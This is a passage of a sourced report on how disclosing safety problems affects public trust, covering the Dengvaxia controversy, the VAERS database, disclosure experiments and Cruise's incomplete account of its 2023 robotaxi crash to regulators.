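Larson and colleagues mainly blamed what came after the warning, including "biased media hype" and inquiries that vilified scientists. In a reply, *Cause and consequence of loss in vaccine trust*, Dans, Dans and colleagues (2018) blamed several failures before the warning, including Sanofi's exaggerated safety claims. They argued that the loss of trust caused the outrage, rather than the other way around.

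The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because none was conducted between 2015 and 2018. A poll in October 2017 would have shown whether trust was already falling before Sanofi's announcement. Only 52% of the children on Cebu's list received the vaccine that summer, which may mean that many parents already had doubts, or just that a two-month campaign could not reach everyone.

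The announcement alone probably would not have caused the crisis. LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* points out that other countries received the same news and updated their guidelines and labels. But only Brazil had also used Dengvaxia in a public programme, so parents in most other countries had much less to be angry about. The Philippine campaign gave people a real grievance, and the autopsies and prosecutions then linked the vaccine to the deaths of children, most of whom it had not harmed. Sanofi's earlier assurances may also have made its warning more damaging. Experiments on overconfident first statements have tested this effect directly.

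### How much of the lost trust was warranted

Some loss of trust in the health department was warranted. It had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of children on incomplete evidence, skipped local safety trials and threatened the doctors who turned out to be right. Its best defence is that it followed WHO's advice. Even Antonio Dans said of the officials, "If I were them, I'd believe the WHO." That advice makes the decision to start vaccinating more excusable and shifts some of the blame to WHO, but it doesn't excuse the weak monitoring or the threat.

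Parents who concluded that Dengvaxia had killed scores of children were almost certainly wrong, and so were those who decided that the measles vaccine was dangerous, since decades of evidence from many countries supported its safety. But most parents cannot assess such evidence and have to rely on the health department's word, as Knowles and Richards argue people do with most technologies. After officials had been wrong about one vaccine, parents could reasonably trust their assurances about others somewhat less, but it was not reasonable to give up protection against measles, which was killing hundreds of children.

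Officials could have limited this damage by establishing which deaths the vaccine had caused. According to the dengue summit's proceedings, many of the deaths were never properly evaluated. In *Latest science on Dengvaxia* (Lo, 2026), a pathologist argues that no valid study has shown excess deaths from the vaccine. The pathologist also notes that people have recently filed new cases in the courts, including the country's anti-graft court.

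## The US database that publishes unverified reports of vaccine side effects

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a US database where the public can read reports of deaths and other problems after vaccination before anyone has established their cause. Regulators have used it to find rare harms, but people have also used its numbers to make many false claims. Researchers have run a randomised experiment on how reading VAERS reports affects trust in the CDC. The experiment provides better evidence than the before-and-after surveys from the vaccine pauses.

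### From a report to a signal

The CDC and the FDA manage VAERS together. According to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, anyone can submit a report, including patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers, even if they are unsure the vaccine caused the problem. The law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events. Staff try to get more information about serious cases, but they accept reports without judging the cause. *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) recounts that an anaesthetist once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report went into the database.

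Officials collect unverified reports because they want an early warning and confirming a cause takes time. They publish the reports to be open with the public. Morris (2025), in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System*, considers it a strength that independent researchers can examine the reports.

Analysts cannot just count reports, since they rarely know how many people had the vaccine, and publicity makes people report more. The most common method, the proportional reporting ratio, instead looks at the mix of reports. Let *A* be the number of reports of one problem after the vaccine of interest and *B* the number of all other reports about that vaccine. Let *C* and *D* be the same two numbers for other vaccines. The ratio is then

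[*A* / (*A* + *B*)] ÷ [*C* / (*C* + *D*)]

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine mention a blocked bowel, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines. The ratio of these shares is 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4. One common rule flags any ratio above 2 if there are more than three reports and the difference passes a statistical test. If publicity doubled every kind of report about the new vaccine, the ratio would stay at 4. But news stories specifically about blocked bowels would raise it without any new harm. A vaccine that caused many different problems might not have a high ratio for any of them.

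A flagged pattern is only a safety signal, which researchers can test using the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The Datalink combines the medical records of more than 10 million members of nine American healthcare organisations. It covers vaccinated and unvaccinated people, whether or not anybody filed a report. In one design, researchers take vaccinated people who had the problem and check whether it occurred more often in the weeks soon after the injection than later. This compares each person with themselves, so lasting differences between people who do and don't get vaccinated cannot distort the result. The design can miss harms that take months to appear.

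The best-known success of VAERS was revealing a risk from RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus. In July 1999 the CDC published VAERS reports of 15 infants who had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, after receiving the vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the CDC said that the evidence suggested a link but did not establish one, and recommended postponing further doses. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market. The reports were evidently enough to reveal the problem, although a later study that Morris cites estimated that only 47% of intussusception cases after rotavirus vaccination reached VAERS.

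### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Some vaccinated people will die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. If 10 million people with a yearly death rate of 1% get a vaccine, the number who will die within seven days by coincidence is about

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 7/365 ≈ 1,918

The real number depends on who gets vaccinated. It is higher if old people go first, and lower in the first few weeks because people who are very ill tend to put off vaccination.

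The total would also vary by chance, typically by about 44 deaths either way (the square root of 1,918). A vaccine that killed five people per million would add 50 deaths, which an analyst could easily miss by looking only at the total. So a count of all deaths is alarming even when the vaccine is harmless, and it is not much use for detecting harm. Analysts could detect the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from six cases because that combination of symptoms is otherwise so rare.

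### Raw counts in the pandemic

On 5 May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, using a figure from VAERS, told viewers that 3,362 people had "apparently died after getting the COVID vaccine", and that the real number was almost certainly higher. The American vaccination campaign was by then roughly ten times the size of the one in the example, and in a campaign that large about 19,000 people would die by coincidence within a week of an injection.

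Jamieson and colleagues compare Carlson's number with a CDC statement of 26 April that its review had found no evidence that vaccination contributed to any deaths. The statement was too reassuring, since the agencies already knew of three fatal clotting cases after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. By March 2023 VAERS contained 19,476 reports of deaths after Covid-19 vaccination, and the CDC had linked nine deaths to a vaccine, all of them to Johnson & Johnson's. The true number may be higher, because nine includes only the deaths for which investigators could establish a link, but nothing suggests that it is anywhere near 19,476.

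Some people multiplied the counts by 100, citing a statement in a 2010 report that fewer than 1% of adverse events get reported. Morris points out that this was a general remark that covered even sore arms. A much larger share of serious problems gets reported. One study found that VAERS received reports of between 13% and 76% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, depending on the vaccine. Multiplying the counts also counts coincidental health problems as vaccine injuries. Others pointed to the surge in 2021, when people filed nearly half of all reports since 1990, but reports of sunburn and toothache also surged that year.

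Jamieson and colleagues took a random sample of 92 online items that mentioned VAERS and found that 84% asserted or assumed that the vaccines were unsafe. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it includes items that only listed reports. Only 26% described the data accurately, and half of those were fact-checks.

Most Americans did not believe the false claim, though. In an August 2022 survey, 10% thought that the deaths reported to VAERS had been confirmed as caused by Covid-19 vaccines, 27% knew that this was wrong and 63% were unsure. In an earlier round of the survey, 55% of those who thought the deaths were confirmed also believed that the vaccines had killed thousands of Americans. Misreading VAERS may have led them to that belief, or they may have believed it first and assumed that the official data supported it.

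### What people conclude from reading the reports

In 2016, Laura Scherer of the University of Missouri and colleagues tested whether openness about VAERS could build trust. Healio (2016) reports that they surveyed 1,259 adults aged 18 to 70, in three groups. All three groups read the CDC's standard information sheet on the HPV vaccine. The second group also learned what VAERS was and that people had reported 24 disabilities and 7 deaths out of about 10 million vaccinations. The third group read all of this and then the individual reports. The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used* gives the results.

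| What participants read | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old | Trust in the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Information sheet | 73% | Baseline |
| Sheet and VAERS summary | 78% | Slightly higher |
| Sheet, summary and individual reports | 61% | Lower |

With roughly 420 people in each group, the five-point gain in acceptance could be due to chance, but the 12-point drop almost certainly isn't. The third group had seen the same reassuring summary as the second, so the individual reports more than cancelled its effect.

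Scherer stressed that people reacted to the reports without fully believing them. Of those who read them, 40.5% concluded that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths, and only 2.2% that it had caused all seven. The other 57% or so fell in between, so a majority may have thought the vaccine had killed at least one person. For them, becoming less willing to vaccinate a child was not irrational, though even seven deaths in 10 million vaccinations would be a tiny risk. The researchers also suggest that the stories made harm more vivid, or that the medical jargon left people unsure. They doubt that readers saw what they wanted to see, since the effect would then have depended on people's earlier views of vaccines.

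However, the decision was hypothetical, and the CDC both monitors side effects and recommends vaccines, so trust in the agency reflects both roles.

### VAERS under Kennedy

In December 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an anti-vaccine campaigner, cited VAERS counts when he told Louisiana officials that the Covid-19 vaccine was "the deadliest vaccine ever made". Since 2025 he has run the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes both the CDC and the FDA. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine division, left that year. Marks said he left partly because he had tried to prevent Kennedy from getting unfettered access to VAERS, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

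In May 2025 the agencies began publishing follow-up reports as well as the first report on each case. This gives outsiders a fuller record, but some events now have several entries, so counting rows overstates the number of events reported.

That November Vinay Prasad, a senior vaccine regulator at the FDA, wrote in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had killed American children and that the FDA had "never publicly admitted it". The memo mentioned VAERS, but a month later, according to the preface to Morris's paper, the FDA had still not revealed how its researchers reached this conclusion. Either regulators had failed to disclose deaths for years, or Prasad had made a mistake much like Carlson's. Outsiders could not tell which from the public reports, because establishing the cause of a death requires autopsies and medical records.

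In October 2026 HHS (2026) announced a larger set of changes, including a clinic for people who report vaccine injuries, a requirement for electronic health records to capture adverse events, and a simpler way to file reports by phone. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, adds that doctors would be paid for reporting suspected side effects. In the CIDRAP opinion piece, the physician Jake Scott welcomes easier filing but objects that the payments and the clinic would collect suspicions without checking them, which would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose.

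Morris had also called for more reporting, but by having hospital computers send reports automatically. That would depend less on a doctor's opinion than paid reporting does. Either change would make it hard to compare new counts with old ones, so a jump in reports after 2026 will be weak evidence that vaccines have become more dangerous.

### Trust in the CDC and FDA in 2025 and 2026

*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, compares national polls from March 2025 and March–April 2026.

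| Trust health recommendations from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The CDC (all adults) | 77% | 50% |
| The CDC (Democrats) | 92% | 34% |
| The CDC (Independents) | 77% | 47% |
| The CDC (Republicans) | 63% | 67% |
| Their state health department | 80% | 66% |
| Their local health department | 82% | 70% |

In the first poll, about two months into the new administration, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC, so their later loss of trust was not just a reaction to losing the election. In 2026, 68% of the public said that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much. If the CDC's advice did become less reliable, much of the loss of trust was warranted. The rise in trust among Republicans is small enough to be chance, so a year under a vaccine sceptic did little to win over people who had distrusted the agency.

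Similarly, trust in the FDA's vaccine information rose by 10 points among Republicans and fell by 19 among Democrats between 2023 and spring 2025, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that by July 2026, 56% of adults had little or no confidence in agencies like the CDC and FDA to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules.

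None of these polls asked about VAERS or the monitoring of side effects. The later announcements about vaccine injuries are also unlikely to have caused most of the fall in trust, because most of it came before Prasad's memo and the October 2026 plan. In a January 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that 47% trusted the CDC for vaccine information, more than 10 points below the level at the start of the administration but about the same as in September 2025.

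Americans have lost much more trust in the agencies than in the vaccines themselves. The share of adults calling childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% in the Harvard polls, and in October 2026 KFF (2026) still found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines.

### Raw reports or interpreted ones

VAERS, which accepts reports from anyone in the country, is much better than the Vaccine Safety Datalink at detecting side effects as rare as the clotting cases that followed Johnson & Johnson vaccination. The Datalink covers about 3% of Americans. If its members had received 3% of the 18.6 million Johnson & Johnson doses, they would have had about two of the 60 clotting cases, and probably none of the six that prompted the pause. Paul Offit, a prominent vaccine expert, has nevertheless argued that the United States could abolish VAERS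 and rely on the Datalink, because VAERS is mostly "misleading noise".

If regulators collected the reports without publishing them, outsiders would lose a way to check the regulators' work. In the Philippines, two doctors who read a trial report warned about the dengue vaccine long before the health department acted. Public access to VAERS similarly lets researchers see whether a cluster of cases has appeared and how long officials took to respond. Researchers can't tell from VAERS whether officials were right about the cause. They would need the kind of evidence that Prasad's memo left out.

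The case for interpreting the reports for the public rests on how ordinary readers respond. Scherer's participants reacted better to a summary than to the reports themselves. In another experiment, *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research*, 863 unvaccinated people rated researchers' summaries of safety studies as slightly more trustworthy than a CDC page on the same subject. So someone other than the regulator can do the interpreting, which matters now that half the public does not trust the CDC. Scherer's summary might also do less good today, since it relied on people believing the agency's figures.

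An agency could keep the full file open to researchers and give everyone else a summary that includes the number of doses, much as some robotaxi companies publish crashes alongside miles driven. Jamieson and colleagues would also rename VAERS "Vaccine Safety Watch: Incident Reporting System" and label its data as raw and unconfirmed. They have not tested whether this would help, but 63% of Americans are unsure what the death reports mean, so a plainer label could reach many people who have not yet made up their minds.

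## Experiments on candid, vague and late disclosure

In every case so far, researchers lacked a comparable public that had not heard the news. Experimenters can create a comparison group by randomly assigning people to read different statements. The groups are then alike on average, so any difference in their answers afterwards comes from the statements or from chance. This avoids the main problem with the American survey on the Johnson & Johnson pause, which had no comparison group.

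Disclosure experiments are less realistic than studies of actual incidents. Participants usually read an invented announcement for a minute or two, answer at once and bear no consequences. They don't see newspapers contradict the official or hear relatives describe side effects. An online survey cannot reproduce months of inquiries and hostile news like those that followed the dengue vaccine warning in the Philippines. Experiments are therefore better evidence of whether disclosure initially raises or lowers trust than of how large the change is or how long it lasts.

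### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

The Danish researchers who tracked opinion during the AstraZeneca suspensions also ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, reports these experiments, which compared three kinds of message about a vaccine: one that gave clear facts that were neutral or favourable, one that was equally clear about the vaccine's drawbacks, and one that was vague and reassuring.

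People who read about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to get vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the vague message lowered acceptance, weakened trust in the authorities and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. An official who plays down a side effect to keep vaccination rates up may therefore lose trust without getting more people vaccinated.

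Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that people who hesitate because of a known side effect have a reason the authorities can answer, while people who suspect a cover-up are harder to persuade. That seems plausible, but the experiments did not follow people long enough to see whether the first group changed their minds. His claim that openness secures trust in the long term also goes beyond what the experiments measured.

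The word "increases" in the paper's title also needs some care. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, point out that an early experiment in the series lacked a control group that read no message. Its favourable message described a fictional vaccine that was 70% effective and had serious side effects in 1 in 10,000 people. Without a baseline, higher trust after a candid message than after a vague one could mean that candour raised trust or that vagueness lowered it. An official choosing between two drafts of a statement doesn't need to know which, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether disclosing a problem leaves an agency more trusted than before.

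With so many participants, even very small differences can be statistically significant, so the direction of these results is more certain than their practical importance. The direction matches that of the American survey, in which gains in trust outnumbered losses. But the Danish question about "health authorities" and the VAERS experiment's question about the CDC both cover more than the oversight regime.

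### When the details change little

Kerr and colleagues at Cambridge found no such loss of acceptance. In January 2021 they divided 2,097 British adults into five groups. One group read nothing. Another read a "fact box", a table of benefits and harms from the trial of Moderna's vaccine that did not name the vaccine. The other three read a question-and-answer text, an account of how regulators approve vaccines, or an explanation of how vaccines work.

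None of the texts significantly changed people's willingness to get vaccinated or their worry about side effects. Of those who read nothing, 86.9% said they would accept a vaccine, compared with 84.4% of those who read the fact box. With about 420 people in each group, the yes-or-no answers alone could not rule out a real drop in acceptance of up to seven percentage points. The main measure, which combined seven questions, was more informative and gave strong evidence of no effect.

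Readers of the fact box took in at least some of the bad news. The box listed pain at the injection site in 90.1% of vaccinated adults under 65, compared with 18.8% of those given a placebo. Readers estimated that 2,664 people in 10,000 would have mild or moderate side effects, while the group that read nothing estimated 1,783. The readers did not mind this much, and they felt better informed about their decision. However, the typical reader put severe side effects at 50 in 10,000, so a table of numbers does not guarantee that people will understand a rare risk.

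A second experiment with 2,217 people tested messages that stressed uncertainty about the vaccines' effectiveness. Again, willingness did not change significantly. Neither experiment measured trust in the authorities, so they cannot confirm or contradict the Danish result on trust.

The two teams probably got different results on acceptance because they disclosed different things. The Cambridge texts described a vaccine that worked extremely well and mostly caused sore arms, and their readers were already keen. The Danish message emphasized the vaccine's weaknesses. Two trials described in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* support this explanation, since listing more harms made people think the vaccine was riskier. News of an incident is more like the Danish message than the Cambridge texts, so a regulator announcing blood clots should expect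 some people to become less willing to use the product.

Another British trial, from April 2021, compared a balanced message about Covid-19 vaccines with one written to persuade. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that participants overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second experiment, on nuclear power, gave similar results. The researchers, quoted by the Communication Initiative, warn that people who write to persuade "may lose some of their audience's trust". These results concern trust in a text, which is narrower than trust in whoever issued it, but the finding about doubters is useful because they were also the most likely to lose trust during the real pauses.

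Readers do not always trust a complete account more. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) asked 763 Germans who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines to rank four messages by trustworthiness.

| How the message described the vaccine | Ranked it most trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Benefit only, as a percentage ("90% effective") | 29.0% |
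| Benefit and harms, both as numbers of people in 1,000 | 28.3% |
| Benefit only, as a number of people in 1,000 | 23.6% |
| Benefit as a percentage, harms as a number of people in 1,000 | 19.1% |

The last message is the most misleading, because it makes the benefit look large and the harms look small, and people trusted it least. But the only message that gave harms and benefits on the same scale was trusted no more than the bare slogan. Of the same participants, those who thought officials had left something out most often said the main omission was detailed figures on side effects. People may want such figures and still not recognise that a message containing them is more honest.

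### Transparency in government more widely

Political scientists have studied whether disclosing budgets, council minutes and performance data raises trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2022) combined 49 studies of transparency and trust in government and found an average effect of 0.13, which is positive but small by any of the usual standards.

Results also vary around the average. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea.

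If people respond to what they see, the results should be mixed. Opening the files of a well-run department and a badly run one should move trust in opposite directions, as the Bayes' rule example suggests, so the average effect across many departments will be close to zero. A small average therefore doesn't prove that citizens ignore transparency, but it is evidence against the common hope that publishing more will win trust regardless of what is published. Most of this research also concerns routine openness, which is very different from an agency announcing that something has gone wrong.

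### When a confident statement turns out wrong

These experiments all measured people's reactions to a single message, but new evidence often emerges within weeks of an official's first statement. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) followed the first message with new evidence.

In a November 2020 experiment, before most people knew how well the Covid-19 vaccines worked, 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing one. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would let the government lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that restrictions might end. Everyone then imagined looking up the best research a week later and finding that the true figure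 was nearer 40%.

The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. Both trusted the representative less after the contradiction, but people who had read the confident version lost more trust. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations (*d* = 0.34). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who had read the cautious version now trusted the representative more than the average reader of the confident one did, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

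Willingness to get vaccinated also fell further after the confident version (again *d* = 0.34), but the final gap between the groups was only 0.20 and could be due to chance. The official's reputation apparently suffered more than the vaccine's. Batteux and colleagues had found a sharper contrast in an earlier study of investment forecasts, where people blamed an overprecise forecaster but kept their money invested.

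The cautious official was also wrong, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%, but the hedging still limited the damage. People may have remembered the warning that the data were incomplete, or noticed that 40% was closer to the range than to the single figure. The design can't separate these possibilities, because the two versions differed in the range, the explanation and the wording of the promises. The participants were also mostly young women who already had little trust in the government, and they saw the contradiction minutes after the claim.

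The result nevertheless fits events outside the laboratory. Sanofi and the head of the European Medicines Agency each called a vaccine "safe and effective" before having to announce a risk. In the German survey, 242 people had become more sceptical about vaccines and had also found official communication hard to understand. When Wegwarth and colleagues asked them for the main reason it was hard to understand, 37% chose the gap between official claims and how the pandemic turned out, and 35% chose the gap between "90% effective" and the number of vaccinated people who got infected. These respondents had a grievance and were relying on memory, but they described the same problem that the British experiment created.

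Admitting uncertainty can also backfire. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment on an invented pandemic in which people trusted officials less when they said "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". A range and a reason are more useful to the public than a vague doubt. The doubt must also be real. In 2025 the CDC changed its wording on vaccines to stress uncertainty, and psychologists led by Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna tested the effect. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that such small changes in wording affected both trust and behaviour. The message reduced trust in the CDC itself, and Böhm advises officials who express uncertainty to also explain the overall state of the research and what people should do, according to LISAvienna.

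In both the British and CDC experiments, people trusted an official less when the official's stated confidence did not match the evidence, even though uncertainty protected trust in one experiment and damaged it in the other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants public trust to be warranted, but it depends on the public eventually learning what the evidence is.

### Who breaks the news

Crisis researchers call self-disclosure "stealing thunder", a term borrowed from trial lawyers who mention their client's criminal record before the prosecutor can. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, found that people rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did. Those who found the company credible also thought the crisis was less severe. This second effect helps the company but may not help the public, because a fault is equally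 dangerous whoever announces it.

The advantage of self-disclosure depends on people taking the confession at face value. In a mock trial in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003), it vanished when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure was a tactic. A rival, a journalist or an opposition politician can easily make the same accusation against a regulator. Other experiments suggest that the benefit also fades once a product has caused harm, which would make self-disclosure more useful for near misses than for deaths.

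People seem to consider whether a confession was voluntary. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Krylova and colleagues in which people who confessed seemed more credible if nobody else was likely to have found out. This illustrates Liao and Sundar's argument about "expensive" cues. A company gives up very little by publishing a report the evening before a newspaper does.

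Earlier work had found that detailed confessions do more good than vague ones, but in the first days of a crisis the details are often unknown, and public relations staff avoid giving facts they may have to correct. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues therefore tested two things that someone can say early on: why they are coming forward and how they found the problem.

Researchers ran six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a man called Brian, who was either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor whose patient had suffered after poor care. In the version that explained how the politician found the problem, his team had traced the donation through an "extensive investigation". The 201 students in the main experiment gave these ratings of Brian's trustworthiness, from 1 to 9.

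| How students learned of the prohibited donation | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An outside committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how his team found it | 5.73 |

Across all six experiments, Brian's confession and his explanation of how he found the fault each raised his trustworthiness slightly. The paper reports the same effect size for both (*r* = 0.13), but its test statistics, 6.97 for the confession and 3.60 for the explanation, imply that the explanation added only about half as much.

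In the pooled results, the explanation made Brian seem more honest but not more expert. This is disappointing for oversight bodies, because a regulator that describes how its inspectors found a fault gives evidence that they can find the next one. But the students may have had little reason to infer competence, since Brian was investigating his own mistake. None of the experiments involved a regulator reporting on someone else's product, so they mainly measured trust in the operator.

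The explanations were also designed to make the organisation look good. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues accept that a truthful explanation could hurt if a whistleblower had forced the confession or staff had found the fault by luck. If real organisations explain themselves only when the explanation is flattering, the public has reason to suspect that the truth is less flattering when a confession comes without one.

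### How people read silence

Economists have used a simple game to test whether people draw conclusions from missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) paired up players in a laboratory, one as sender and one as receiver. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either show it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more when the guess is high.

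In theory, silence should be impossible to keep up. Suppose nobody reveals their number at first, so receivers guess the average.

| Senders still silent | Average of their numbers | Who gains by showing their number |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At each step, the silent senders with the best numbers gain by disclosing, which lowers the average among those who stay silent. In the end, only senders with a 1, the worst number, have nothing to gain by disclosing, so receivers can assume that a silent sender has a 1. If the public reasoned this way about companies and regulators, they would disclose without a law requiring it.

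Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, so they guessed too high. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, so those who hid low numbers were taking advantage of a mistake that receivers really made.

Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback on the true numbers. The public seldom gets such feedback, because people don't find out about incidents that organisations successfully hide. People outside the laboratory also face a harder task, because most of them don't know whether a company has an incident to report, whereas a receiver in the game knows that the sender has a number.

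The incentive to hide follows with a little arithmetic. Suppose that trust in an organisation stands at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, that admitting an incident would lower it to 0.55 and that exposure by someone else would lower it to 0.25 (these numbers are invented). If people read nothing into silence and *q* is the chance of exposure, hiding leaves trust at an average of

0.60 − 0.35*q*

which is more than 0.55 whenever *q* is below one in seven. An organisation that cares only about being trusted would then keep quiet about anything it expected to stay hidden with a probability of more than about 86%. If people were suspicious enough for silence to lower their trust to 0.50, admitting the incident would always be the better choice.

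Organisations rarely care only about trust. Petersen and colleagues found that candour about drawbacks also makes people less willing to use the product. A company that depends on sales, or an agency that ministers judge by vaccination rates, therefore has reason to stay silent even when the risk of exposure is well above one in seven.

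## Robotaxis: Cruise's incomplete account of a 2023 crash, and crash data since

After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, publicised that a human driver had started the crash but left out what its own car did next. A magazine reported the missing part four days later, and within the month California had ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise then published the firm's report (Cruise, 2024).

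### What Cruise knew and whom it told

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software was designed to pull over after a side impact and mistook the collision for one, so the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

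The first news stories mentioned only the robotaxi. Cruise had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its managers spent the night trying to correct the story. At 12:16 a.m. the press team drafted a line saying that the robotaxi had stopped completely right after the impact, which nobody on the team yet knew was false. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a group chat that the robotaxi had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered this. Senior leaders then considered correcting the company's public statement and decided not to, and press staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon.

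| Audience | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | How the full story reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video without the dragging, and the false line | A Forbes story on 6 October, quoting a city politician |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | A video call with a failing picture, then a full copy of the video | From the copy |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | A video, though the two sides disagree about how much of it | From another agency; Cruise sent a full copy on 13 October |
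| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | A phone call | A full copy on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | At the meeting |

Cruise's staff did not volunteer the dragging at any of these meetings. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions, even though notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". The city officials, who could see the video clearly, noticed the movement and asked about it. The DMV says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had shown the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer could not settle which account was right. Cruise also says it offered the video to the CPUC's analyst by phone,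 but the analyst denied this in a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023).

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse. The agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first report and said in its ten-day report that it had nothing to add. A paralegal prepared both with little supervision. Cruise did not correct the record until 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

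Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It argued that Cruise would hardly have hidden the full video from one regulator while sending it to another. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Cruise and GM were both Quinn Emanuel's clients and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge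 concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA, so Quinn Emanuel's argument about the video does not rebut it.

### The cost of the crash and the cost of the account

Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million (SFist, 2024), and it recalled 950 cars to fix the software. It would have had to compensate her and fix the fault even if it had been fully candid.

The fines were for Cruise's incomplete account of the crash. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* for the two deficient reports, although NHTSA already had the video when the first report arrived. It paid another $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information. The fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the reported settlement.

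The suspension of 24 October was far more damaging. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had reason to act on safety alone, since it had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine (InsideEVs).

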